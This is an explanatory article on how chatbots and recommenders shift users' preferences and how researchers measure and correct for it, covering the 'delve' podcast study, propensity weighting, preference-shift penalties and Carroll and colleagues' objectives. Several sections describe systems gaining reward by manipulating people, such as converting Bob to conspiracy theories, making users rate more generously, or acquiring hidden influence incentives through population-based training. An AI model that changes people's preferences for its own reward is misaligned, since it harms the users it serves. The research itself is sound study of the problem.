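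Later work has used reactions from real people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. They then had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. The researchers deliberately optimized for persuasion, whereas the 2024 experiments optimized only for the approval of simulated users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in public use whose developers tested every update on live users and judged the update mainly by how many people engaged with the chatbot and how much. This shows that developers do select chatbots by how users respond, though it is far from evidence of manipulation.

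Targeted influence is hard to detect in an average. Suppose a chatbot makes 2% of its users 30 percentage points more likely to do something harmful and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.6 points. If about half of people would do it anyway, the formula for holdouts shows that detecting this effect would take a holdout of about 54,000 people. If the researchers could identify the vulnerable users in advance, a holdout of about two dozen of them would be enough. An experimenter who suspects this kind of influence should measure dependence and gullibility before assigning anyone to a group, and report the results for the vulnerable users separately.

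### The word "delve"

ChatGPT was released to the public all at once, on 30 November 2022, with no randomly chosen control group. Yakura and colleagues nevertheless estimated its effect on how people speak. They had OpenAI's models edit texts that people had written before the release, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions. "Delve" was at or near the top. They then looked for it in podcasts, keeping only the 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted, because an improvising speaker can't paste in a chatbot's sentence.

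In place of a holdout they used other words, with a method called synthetic control. Let y(t) be the share of episodes in month t that contain "delve", and let d₁(t), d₂(t) and so on be the shares for words that the models neither favour nor avoid. The estimated effect is

gap(t) = y(t) − [w₁·d₁(t) + w₂·d₂(t) + …]

The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the mixture matched the use of "delve" as closely as possible in the years before ChatGPT's release. If the mixture would have kept matching it without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT caused any later gap.

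In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above the mixture of comparison words between 13 and 18 months after the release. The estimate was 32% for education podcasts, which was not quite statistically significant, and 31% for business podcasts. Sports podcasts showed a slight decline. When the researchers treated each comparison word as if it were the affected one, few departed from their mixtures as much as "delve" did. When they repeated the analysis with an earlier, false release date, the words that the models favoured most showed no change. Of the 36 most favoured words, 28 rose after the real release.

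Several things could still bias the estimate. ChatGPT may also have increased the use of the comparison words. If it had raised them by 5% and "delve" by 50%, the measured rise in "delve" would be only about 43%. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, so some scripted episodes will have got past it. Anything else that began in late 2022 and favoured the same words would also be counted as ChatGPT's effect, although it is hard to think of a good candidate.

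The result also depends on when usage is measured. The use of "delve" fell from mid-2024, and in science and technology podcasts it dropped to 15% below the mixture. By then people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Avoiding a word because chatbots use it often is also a form of influence, so an analyst who averaged the rise and the fall might have concluded that chatbots had hardly any influence.

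One advantage of the method over a holdout is that it includes spillovers. A person who picks up "delve" from a colleague counts towards the estimate even if she has never opened ChatGPT. But the method would be difficult to repeat for preferences. Yakura and colleagues had thousands of words to choose from, monthly data for years beforehand, and about 18 months in which one company's model, with a very recognisable style, dominated the market. Surveys rarely measure what people want that often or for that long, and users now divide their time among many models.

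An analyst can sometimes measure a single release's influence by comparing users it affects to different degrees. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) uses this approach. A new version may improve a lot at programming and only a little at writing, so people who mostly program experience a bigger change. On artificial data where the true effect on engagement was known, the basic method recovered 81% to 88% of it. Applying the method to preferences would require assuming that, without the release, programmers' and writers' preferences would have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful.

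The spread of "delve" also matters for training. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already reported that the models' typical words were becoming more common in the abstracts and talks of machine-learning conferences. A developer who collects new human writing or speech to train the next model will therefore collect some of the last model's habits, even from people who wrote every word themselves. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent anchor for such training.

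### Experiments that a company could run

The easiest experiment is to randomly assign users to different versions of the model, as Velez and colleagues did and as developers already do when they test updates. Like a comparison with last year's software, it misses the effects of anything both versions do equally, such as flattering users.

*Delayed access* comes closer to measuring the effect of the chatbot as a whole. The company admits a random half of its new customers in January and the rest in July. This is easier to justify than a permanent holdout because everyone eventually gets the product, but it can't measure effects that take longer than six months to appear. The company should also ask the people waiting whether they use a rival chatbot. Many will, and for them the experiment measures only what the company's own chatbot adds beyond the rival.

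Withholding memory or personalization isolates the effect of a chatbot using information about someone. Akbulut and colleagues compared three chatbots. One had no such information, one had access to earlier sessions, and one had access to participants' answers to a long questionnaire. Most of the changes over the five days were similar in all three groups. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the shared change came from chatting and how much from answering the same questions every day.

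The last two designs work better together. Suppose the company switches memory off for everyone for two weeks in July. As in the feed swap, a difference beyond chance between what the January and July customers ask for or accept then comes from the January group's six months of experience. If the company leaves memory on for a random part of the January group, it can also see how much their requests and choices depend on what the chatbot has stored about them.

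To measure attitudes and preferences, the company should question people outside the chatbot, both before they get access and afterwards, because answers given inside it may reflect the model's latest replies. People answering in writing at home may even use a chatbot to write their answers, so spoken interviews or simple choices are safer. Asking people about a subject beforehand can make them notice it later. Researchers can check for this by skipping the first round of questions for a random half of each group. They should also ask again some months later, since most of a 12.9-point effect can disappear within a year.

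The questions can also separate beliefs from preferences. The viewer who asked a chatbot what to watch may now choose true crime because the chatbot told her that a particular series was well researched. To test this, an interviewer could offer the January and July groups the same unfamiliar titles, with the same short descriptions and independent quality ratings. If the January group still chose more true crime, the reason could not be what its members had heard about particular series.

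## Discounting the influence during training

Even if the video service knows that its recommender caused 9 of the 15 points, ordinary retraining still counts all 15 as demand. To avoid this, the engineers could correct the data before training, penalize the model for changing viewers' preferences, or design the training so that the model gains nothing by changing them.

### Weighting responses by how likely they were

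*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares recommending a film with giving a patient a drug, since both usually go to the people they are expected to suit. To correct for the resulting confounding, the paper uses *inverse propensity weighting*, which divides each response by its propensity, the chance that the data would include it.

Suppose the service in the earlier invented example, with 1,000 fans and 1,000 non-fans, shows a comedy to everyone who doesn't get the true crime.

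| | Shown | Watched | Chance of being shown | Watched ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True crime, fans | 900 | 450 | 0.9 | 500 |
| True crime, others | 100 | 15 | 0.1 | 150 |
| Comedy, fans | 100 | 30 | 0.1 | 300 |
| Comedy, others | 900 | 360 | 0.9 | 400 |

In the raw log, 46.5% of the people who were shown the true crime title watched it, against 39% for the comedy. After weighting, the totals out of 2,000 are 650 (32.5%) for the true crime and 700 (35%) for the comedy, so the comedy would do better if the service showed both titles to everyone. The weights work because a non-fan who was shown the true crime had a one-in-ten chance of being shown it, so she represents ten people like her, nine of whom were not.

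In training, the engineers apply the same weights to the model's errors. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives the standard form:

corrected error = (1/N) × the sum, over all recorded responses, of (error / propensity)

N is the number of possible viewer-item pairs. A pair with propensity p appears in the data with probability p and has weight 1/p when it does, so each pair counts once on average.

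Schnabel and colleagues tested this on partly artificial film ratings, where they knew every rating but revealed only about 5%, mostly high ones. They compared two flawed sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second predicted five stars for an equal number of four-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. On the visible ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked far better. The weighted estimates were correct on average.

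Weighting adds noise. In the example, each of the 15 non-fans who watched the true crime counts ten times. If 20 non-fans had watched it instead of 15, which could easily happen by chance, the comedy's lead would have disappeared. Without overlap, some groups have no responses to weight.

The engineers also need to know the propensities. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) points out that the method is unbiased only if the propensities are correct, and that checking them is still an open problem in complex settings. A service can record the odds it used when it chose an item at random, but it can only estimate the odds that a viewer would have found the item by searching.

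YouTube has tested a correction of this kind on live traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports effects on watch time of less than 1%, in tests of single components rather than a whole new recommender. In one test, YouTube explored at random on 5% of traffic, and watch time rose by 0.07%. These figures measure viewing, though, and a better estimate of what people like might not increase it.

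### Breaking the loop

Krauth and colleagues adapt the weights to a recommender that keeps retraining. Its next recommendation depends on every earlier response, which seems to make the propensity hopelessly complicated. But past responses can affect the next recommendation only through the model's current estimates of people's tastes. It is therefore enough to divide by

P(the system recommends this item | its current estimates)

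which the service can calculate at the moment it makes the recommendation.

In their earlier example, the system mistakenly concludes that two viewers have the same taste because it has shown both of them only drama. Suppose it still has a 2% chance of showing science fiction. When it does show a science-fiction film, the viewer's response gets a weight of 50, and the difference between the two viewers starts to show in the model.

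Many services never recommend the same item to a person twice. Once a viewer has seen a film, its propensity falls to zero, and ordinary weighting breaks down. Krauth and colleagues get around this by reusing the response she gave when she did see the film. In the simplest case, where the system makes one recommendation at a time, a response from step s has this weight at step t:

weight = N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/propensity]

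Just after the response, t equals s and the weight is close to the usual 1/propensity. As t grows, the propensity matters less. When the system has recommended every item to everyone, t equals N and all responses have the same weight, as they should, because nothing is missing any more.

Krauth and colleagues tested the method in simulations. In one, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it reduced the squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. It also made predictions more accurate in two other simulated services, though a model trained on randomly chosen items usually did better still. The method made recommendations less alike in one of these services and more alike in the other. Training on random items also made recommendations more alike in the second service, so the feedback loop had not caused the similarity there.

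### The viewer who has already changed

Krauth and colleagues assume that a viewer would respond to the same recommendation in the same way at any time, which lets them reuse her old responses. In their causal diagram, a single set of true preferences influences all her ratings, and no arrow leads from the recommendations to those preferences. The method therefore corrects for what the system chose to show her, but not for any change in her preferences.

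Suppose the true-crime service's engineers weight December's data so that it resembles the holdout's feed. They will find that viewers choose true crime 30% of the time, as in the feed swap, which removes the 5 points that came from the feed. But the holdout's figure is 26%, and the weights cannot remove the other 4 points, because viewers really do choose that way in December. If the engineers pool the whole year's data, they get a mixture of January's and December's tastes, which may not describe anyone at any time.

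Krauth and colleagues note that an engineer can extend the method by letting the estimated preferences vary over time. The model could then track a change in a viewer's taste from 20% to 30%, but it would not estimate what her taste would have become under a different feed.

Weighting also depends on the service collecting some rare responses. Luo and colleagues suggest that before the bedtime campaign, the Chinese video platform showed some users too little celebrity content for their ordinary responses to update the recommender. And if a campaign creates some of the taste it reveals, weighting the new responses correctly will not separate the taste it created from the taste that was already there.

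### Predicting how a feed will change people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a service predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before launching it. The service would do this with a model trained on the log of users' past feeds and choices.

Since the log doesn't contain preferences, the researchers assume a rule that connects preferences to choices:

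P(she chooses x) is proportional to (share of x in the feed) × e^(β × value of x to her)

The larger β is, the more reliably she picks what she values most. Under the rule, with two genres, her odds of choosing true crime equal its odds in the feed times a factor for taste. If true crime makes up 35% of the feed and 35% of her choices, the factor is 1, and she has no special liking for it. If it makes up only 28% of the feed but still 35% of her choices, the factor is about 1.4. This separates a changed taste from a changed feed, but only if the rule is correct. If viewers mostly pick whatever is in the top row, and true crime is usually there, the model will wrongly count the effect of its position as taste.

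A neural network takes a viewer's history and produces probabilities for her current preferences. The choice rule turns these into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until such predictions match what people chose. To test a new recommender, the service lets it pick a feed for a simulated viewer, draws a choice from the model, adds both to her history and repeats. Carroll and colleagues also describe how to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, then predict how they would have changed under another recommender. This is useful because a service's existing users have already been influenced.

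The researchers' ideal baseline for natural preference shifts would be a person who could see and consider the whole catalogue without help, but they settle for a simulated random feed.

### The penalty

The researchers then train a new recommender to maximize

engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by natural preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two terms count. All three terms judge the same items, the ones the viewer chooses while using the new recommender. Suppose a year of the feed would lead her to choose a true-crime series worth 8 to her as she is now, 3 to her as she was in January, and 5 to her as she would have been under the random feed. Another feed would lead her to a drama worth 6 by each standard. Ordinary training prefers the true crime, 8 to 6. With equal weights, the new objective prefers the drama, 18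 to 16.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users' preferences drifted towards whatever the feed made convenient. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there. The researchers collected 10,000 ten-step histories to train and check the user model. They first trained and judged recommenders with the simulated users themselves, so that errors in the user model wouldn't affect the test of the penalty.

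Some of the recommenders optimized only for the immediate response. The others used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to maximize the total over all ten steps.

| | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
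| Immediate response, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement and drove most users to one region of the circle, where the content they watched was worth nothing to them by their initial preferences. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both comparison standards. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30%, and the penalized system got less engagement than the simplest system in the table, so a company might not adopt the penalty voluntarily.

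A real service would have to train on the learned model of its users. When the researchers did this and evaluated the result on the true simulated users, the penalized system scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43, nearly as well as before. The learned model was less reliable for evaluation. It scored the unpenalized reinforcement learner from the table at +2.05 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, so it was good enough to choose between them. But an operator who used it to evaluate only the unpenalized system would have thought that system served people's natural preferences reasonably well.

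### What the simulation leaves open

The researchers designed the setting so that the system would benefit from manipulation, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Their results show that a penalty can restrain a system that benefits from changing people, but not how often real recommenders benefit from doing so. They also gave the method the correct choice rule. When they deliberately gave it a somewhat wrong one, its estimates of preferences remained fairly good, but its predictions of choices got worse. The worse predictions are encouraging because a real service can check predicted choices against actual ones and look for a better rule.

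A harder problem is that the model is learned from a log. The two explanations in the small model of taste and feed fitted the same log but imply different natural preferences, so they would also give different penalties. The simulated data came from a mixture of recommenders, which helps to separate such explanations. Carroll and colleagues hope that real services have similarly varied data, but a service that has always used much the same recommender may not.

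The penalty also applies to good changes, such as the pupil's new love of prime numbers. The researchers accept this as a consequence of being cautious. They call natural shifts "safe" only in the sense that they trust such shifts not to be especially harmful, and they say any list of safe shifts will leave out some harmless ones.

Enough engagement can outweigh any fixed penalty, so a service might prefer a firm limit on how far it may shift people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran favour constraints on a system's influence over how preferences develop. Applying a limit would still require estimating the shift, with the same difficulties.

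No one appears to have published a test of the penalty on real users. The true-crime service could run one with the methods described earlier. It would give one random group of new viewers the penalized recommender for a year and another the ordinary one, then show both groups the holdout's feed. If the penalty worked, the lasting change in the first group would be smaller than 4 points.

### Planning less far ahead

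A penalty counteracts the reward a system gets for changing people but leaves that reward in place. Another approach is to remove the reward. The simplest way to try this is to shorten the system's *horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up its reward.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why a long planning horizon can be dangerous. In their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the first exposure scores −100 because he hates it, and each later one scores +100 because he has changed. A system that plans one or two steps ahead gains nothing by influencing him, but one that plans three or more steps ahead does. They also prove a more general result for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences, where a change from the first to the second is permanent. If the average reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, every best policy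 changes the person once the horizon is long enough. They call this an influence incentive. For example, if a service loses 20 hours of viewing while a viewer resists being converted to true crime, then gains 2 hours a week, it comes out ahead after ten weeks.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, YouTube's system used a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. That is too short for training to directly reward a taste that takes months to form.

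*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a reward for influence removed from one part of training can return through another. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The shift is not always harmful, since a collision alarm that works also changes its own data by preventing collisions.

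The researchers built a simple test in which a learner could take an action that lost it half a point immediately but gained it a full point in the next round. A learner that considers only the current round should never take this action, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a common technique called population-based training. These learners often took the action. Each learner's own training was still short-sighted, but those that had given up points earlier were scoring higher when the copies were made, so the selection favoured them.

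Even without selection, one standard learning method that was set to ignore the future completely gave up immediate reward 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it took the action that gave up reward, it also tended to receive the reward from having taken that action the round before.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. When accuracy was above 60%, it changed them more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. A company could produce a similar effect without any special algorithm. If it tests many short-sighted recommenders and keeps whichever has the most engagement after three months, it may select for those that change people in profitable ways.

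Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would get the benefit of any reward it gave up. The method worked well in the simple test but not in the news simulation.

A short horizon can also create an influence incentive. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, clickbait gets an immediate click but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A system with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait because the loss of trust comes later, while a system that plans further ahead avoids it. Clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to cause slow changes that are rewarded only later, but it also leaves out the delayed harm from quick changes, so no single horizon avoids both problems.

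### Ignoring the gains that come through the viewer

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon and remove one source of reward. They start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. For a video service it might contain these paths:

- recommendation → watching now → reward
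- recommendation → satisfaction with the service → more visits → reward
- recommendation → taste → watching later → reward

In the paper's terms, a system has a control incentive over the viewer's taste if a path runs from its action, through her taste, to its reward. To remove the incentive, the researchers cut the arrow from the recommendation to taste when they calculate the reward. The system still gets credit for a good choice now and for a viewer who returns because she likes the service. For later viewing, it gets only the credit it would have earned if her taste had developed under some default, such as a random feed.

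Suppose the service compares two feeds over two months, with these invented rewards.

| | This month | Next month, with the taste this feed produces | Next month, with her default taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly true crime | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Mixed | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary training adds the first two columns and chooses true crime, 13 to 11. The path-specific objective adds the first and third and chooses the mixed feed, 10 to 8. It excludes any engagement gained by changing the viewer's preferences, whereas the penalty still counts engagement under the changed preferences as one of its three terms.

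Another example in the paper shows what such a system does when a change has already happened. A robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person into the river. With a path-specific objective, it takes the long way round, but it takes the short path if the person happens to fall in. Similarly, a recommender trained this way may have no reason to give a viewer a taste for true crime, but it can serve a taste that last year's recommender gave her, and it does nothing to undo the 4 points.

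The calculation is harder than it looks in the diagram. To measure the figures in the last column, the service would have to observe the viewer after a month of true crime, but with the taste she would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, no experiment can identify such an effect without further assumptions. They calculate it in simulation. To do the same, a service would need a model of how preferences change, as it would for the penalty. Its engineers would also have to decide which parts of the diagram are off limits. They might protect taste but not satisfaction, even though a viewer may be satisfied only because she has acquired the taste.

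### Changing people without an incentive to

The path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalizes changing a viewer. If a third feed scored 6 this month and 6 next month by her default taste, the system would choose it, even if it changed her far more than the true crime would. By the definition in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, that is still an influence incentive, because every best policy changes her. Farquhar and colleagues remove only the system's gain from the change.

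They acknowledge that their method is safe only if what the system affects is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. In the same simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues used, path-specific objectives reduced but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see, so an accurate recommender that keeps showing them the same topic will change their interests. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift.

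Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many sides. In the experiment on X, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed changed people's views on current issues, which gives some reason to doubt this. But nobody outside the company knows whether the algorithm's training rewarded it for changing opinions.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a recommender designed only to learn users' tastes, on the assumption that those tastes are fixed. In the mathematical model, however, users are drawn towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions it learns their preferences correctly despite its false assumption, but by then it has helped to shape them. The result depends on how much it explores. A recommender that mostly repeats what has worked so far can push groups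 of users apart, even though its objective does not reward polarization.

Krueger and colleagues warn that rewarding a system for leaving people's preferences as they are is different from removing its incentive to change them, and often worse. People also change their minds because of good arguments and new evidence, and a system rewarded for preserving their preferences would have a reason to withhold both.

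## Choosing between earlier, counterfactual and later preferences

All these corrections need a target, and the video service could try to satisfy the taste reflected in any of four measurements. Viewers chose true crime 20% of the time in January, before the recommender had affected them. In December, the figure was 26% in the holdout, 30% among exposed viewers shown the holdout's feed, and 35% among exposed viewers shown their own feeds.

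The 35% is the weakest candidate because it depends on what the recommender shows as well as on what viewers like. Some of the extra 5 points may come from titles that suit viewers unusually well, and the service could check this by asking people afterwards whether they were glad they had watched. More evidence of that kind won't settle the choice among the other three figures, because they can all be exactly right. They measure what viewers wanted a year ago, what they would want now if they had never had the recommender, and what they do want now.

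Developers usually choose between earlier, counterfactual and later preferences without noticing. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), they either align the system to a fixed set of values or personalize it to the preferences it currently infers, and both approaches ignore later change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shifted over time, suggests that the right choice depends on why they shifted. If people's later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, an AI system should follow them. If people had stopped weighing all the information in front of them, a developer could reasonably ignore the change.

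### When actions change the standard

Engineers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. It has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, extend this to a *dynamic-reward* process, in which the person's state of mind θ can change too. The rule for what happens next becomes

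T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the next state of the world s and the next state of mind θ, given the current ones and the system's action a. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so an action can change the standard by which the person will judge later actions. The person can also judge situations in which she would think differently. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

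When one policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, the system should presumably follow it. Otherwise the process is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide which state of mind's standards to use.

The earlier case of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous in this sense. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer by the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his original state. These are the rewards per step:

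| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By the original Bob's standards | 10 | −100 |
| By the converted Bob's standards | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the total reward Bob feels at the time of each step. Over H steps, doing nothing gives a reward of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100(H − 1) − 100. Over two steps, conspiracy theories give 0 and doing nothing gives 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, conspiracy theories give 100 and doing nothing gives 30, so the system converts him. The original Bob would score those three steps of conspiracy theories at −300, and the converted Bob would score them at +300.

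The original Bob could give conversion a much lower score to reflect how much he minds it, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no end. A cleverer formula can't settle the matter either, because the same numbers also fit the earlier story about exercise, and any rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

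### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose standards should count. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the reward for what happens at step t, judged by the standards of state of mind θ, and each sum runs over all steps. The person begins in state θ₀ and ends in θ_H. π_noop is the policy of doing nothing.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
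| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores everyone she was before the system changed her |
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Later changes can't earn the system anything | Holds her to old preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ rₜ(θ), averaged over the states θ she might be in at step t under π_noop | She would have changed anyway | Gives up on improving on the baseline |
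| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), but only with policies that leave her preferences to develop as under π_noop | Rules out influence altogether | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) for the present step only | A system can't plan for changes it doesn't consider | Quick influence still pays |
| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ*) for one chosen θ* | Some standard is the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
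| Unambiguous desirability | No single sum: every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as π_noop | Nobody she might become should lose | Often permits only inaction |

The penalized recommender from the previous section combines three of these by adding up engagement as measured by current, initial and natural preferences. The standard θ* in privileged reward could be an idealized preference, such as what the person would want if she were fully informed.

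*Real-time reward* is roughly what a recommender maximizes when it learns from clicks over a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which maximizing it means acting against every standard the person could have. By her original standards, doing nothing is worth 5 a step and influencing her is worth 0. By her altered standards, doing nothing is worth 25 and influencing her 20. Doing nothing is better by 5 points either way, but the altered person scores everything higher. A system that influences her twice and then stops therefore collects 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 over three steps, against 15 for leaving her alone. A service that relied on star ratings could gain in the same way by making its viewers rate more generously. Real-time reward could be defended on the grounds that higher scores mean she is happier, but only if her scores before and after the change are on the same scale,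 which philosophers and economists dispute.

*Final reward* is even more permissive. It would lead the system to convert Bob even if the system planned only one step ahead, because the converted Bob rates that step 100, while an unconverted Bob would rate inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots on ratings, which people give only after an answer could have influenced them.

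*Myopic reward* has the drawbacks of short horizons described earlier, and it can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video based only on a prediction of how long the user would watch in that session. But if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of the system's recommendations, the predictions come to reflect what the system will do next. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session.

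### Holding people to what they first wanted

Aiming at the January taste of 20% corresponds to initial reward. This is appealing because the system is scored against a taste already on record, so it can't raise its score by giving viewers a taste that is easier to satisfy.

The drawback is clearest if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences. Judged by those preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he begins to doubt them by himself, the system keeps showing them to him until he believes them again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again every year may not help, because if the system has kept him in his beliefs, he will probably ask for more of the same. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy habits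 of thought. It would keep encouraging those habits, even if he would otherwise have questioned them.

On the video service, lock-in would mean treating the 6 points of natural shift as a mistake, so viewers who became curious about the trial would keep getting last January's mixture. The January figure may not deserve that much weight. Kanwal and Tran review research in which making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain. For a viewer who had never thought much about true crime, the 20% reflects a habit of not choosing it more than a considered view.

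An earlier preference sometimes seems to have a special claim. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Alice made the first request in anticipation of the second, so obeying the second would defeat the purpose of the first. She also may not have changed her mind. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, with immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values that coexist. People often plan to resist a temptation while it is distant, then give in as it gets closer. If that is what happened, Alice still has her goal, and the assistant is choosing between two things she wants now. But if she has spent a year on the diet and concluded that it makes her miserable, her request for fast food reflects a real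 change in preference.

Philosophers have asked whether desires matter once a person has lost them. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, though Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts his argument. The University of Oxford's *Past Desires and Well-being*, a summary of a talk, separates desires that are conditional on the person still having them from those that are not. Most tastes are presumably conditional. A viewer may want in January to watch comedies in December, but only if she still likes them then. Alice's wish to be refused fast food was unconditional, since she meant it to hold even after she stopped wanting to be refused.

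According to the talk, if a person's well-being consists in getting what she wants, fulfilling a desire she no longer has does not add to it, even if the desire was unconditional. That counts against the 20% as a measure of what is good for viewers now. Alice's assistant might still have another reason to keep its word, such as respect for a decision she made about her own life.

### The reluctant poet

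Even with a fixed anchor, a system can have a reason to change someone's preferences, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate it and want to stop.

An assistant that maximizes initial reward judges everything by the ambitious Derek's standards, which rank being a poet highest. So it encourages him to write, and continues after he has changed his mind, even though every further step of the poet's life is worth −10 by his new standards. The change in his preferences is a side effect of his becoming a poet. The assistant isn't trying to cause it and gets no reward for doing so.

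Natural-shifts reward gives the same result. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry, so his natural preferences are the ambitious ones. Under real-time reward, which does so badly with Bob, the assistant leaves Derek alone because his misery counts as he feels it.

Carroll and colleagues regard pushing Derek into poetry as the wrong result, but grant that readers may disagree. There is a case for it, since Derek knew that poetry wouldn't make him happy and wanted it anyway, so his ambition doesn't rest on a mistake about his future feelings. Plenty of people are also glad to have done things they hated at the time. Either way, the example shows that which preferences the system serves is a separate question from how much it changes the person. A service meant to limit that change has to measure or constrain it directly.

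### Serving the person she would have been

The 26% corresponds to natural-shifts reward, which accounts for preference changes caused by the trial in the news and by growing older, but not for those caused by the recommender. When nobody knows how a person would have changed without the recommender, the objective averages over the possibilities.

Suppose that, without the recommender, a viewer would have had a 10% chance of becoming a true-crime fan by December. A fan would rate an evening of true crime at 9 and anyone else would rate it at 3, while both would rate a drama at 5. The system scores the true crime at 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6 and recommends the drama. It would do this even if she is now a fan, because the calculation doesn't use her present taste.

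The objective also treats the baseline as the best possible outcome. Carroll and colleagues point out that this rules out helping people change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, which would leave the job-seeker resigned to her situation.

The natural self may even be more gullible than the real one. In the earlier clickbait example, if the baseline is an ordinary news feed, the user on that feed never has the experience that would disillusion her, so she still rates clickbait highly. A system that serves her natural preferences will show clickbait at every step to the real user, who has already learned to distrust it. This objective discards the preference changes that the system caused, including useful ones such as learning from bad experience as well as harmful ones.

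### Giving every possible self a veto

The last objective in the table doesn't try to pick the right self. It requires that every state of mind the person could reach should rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

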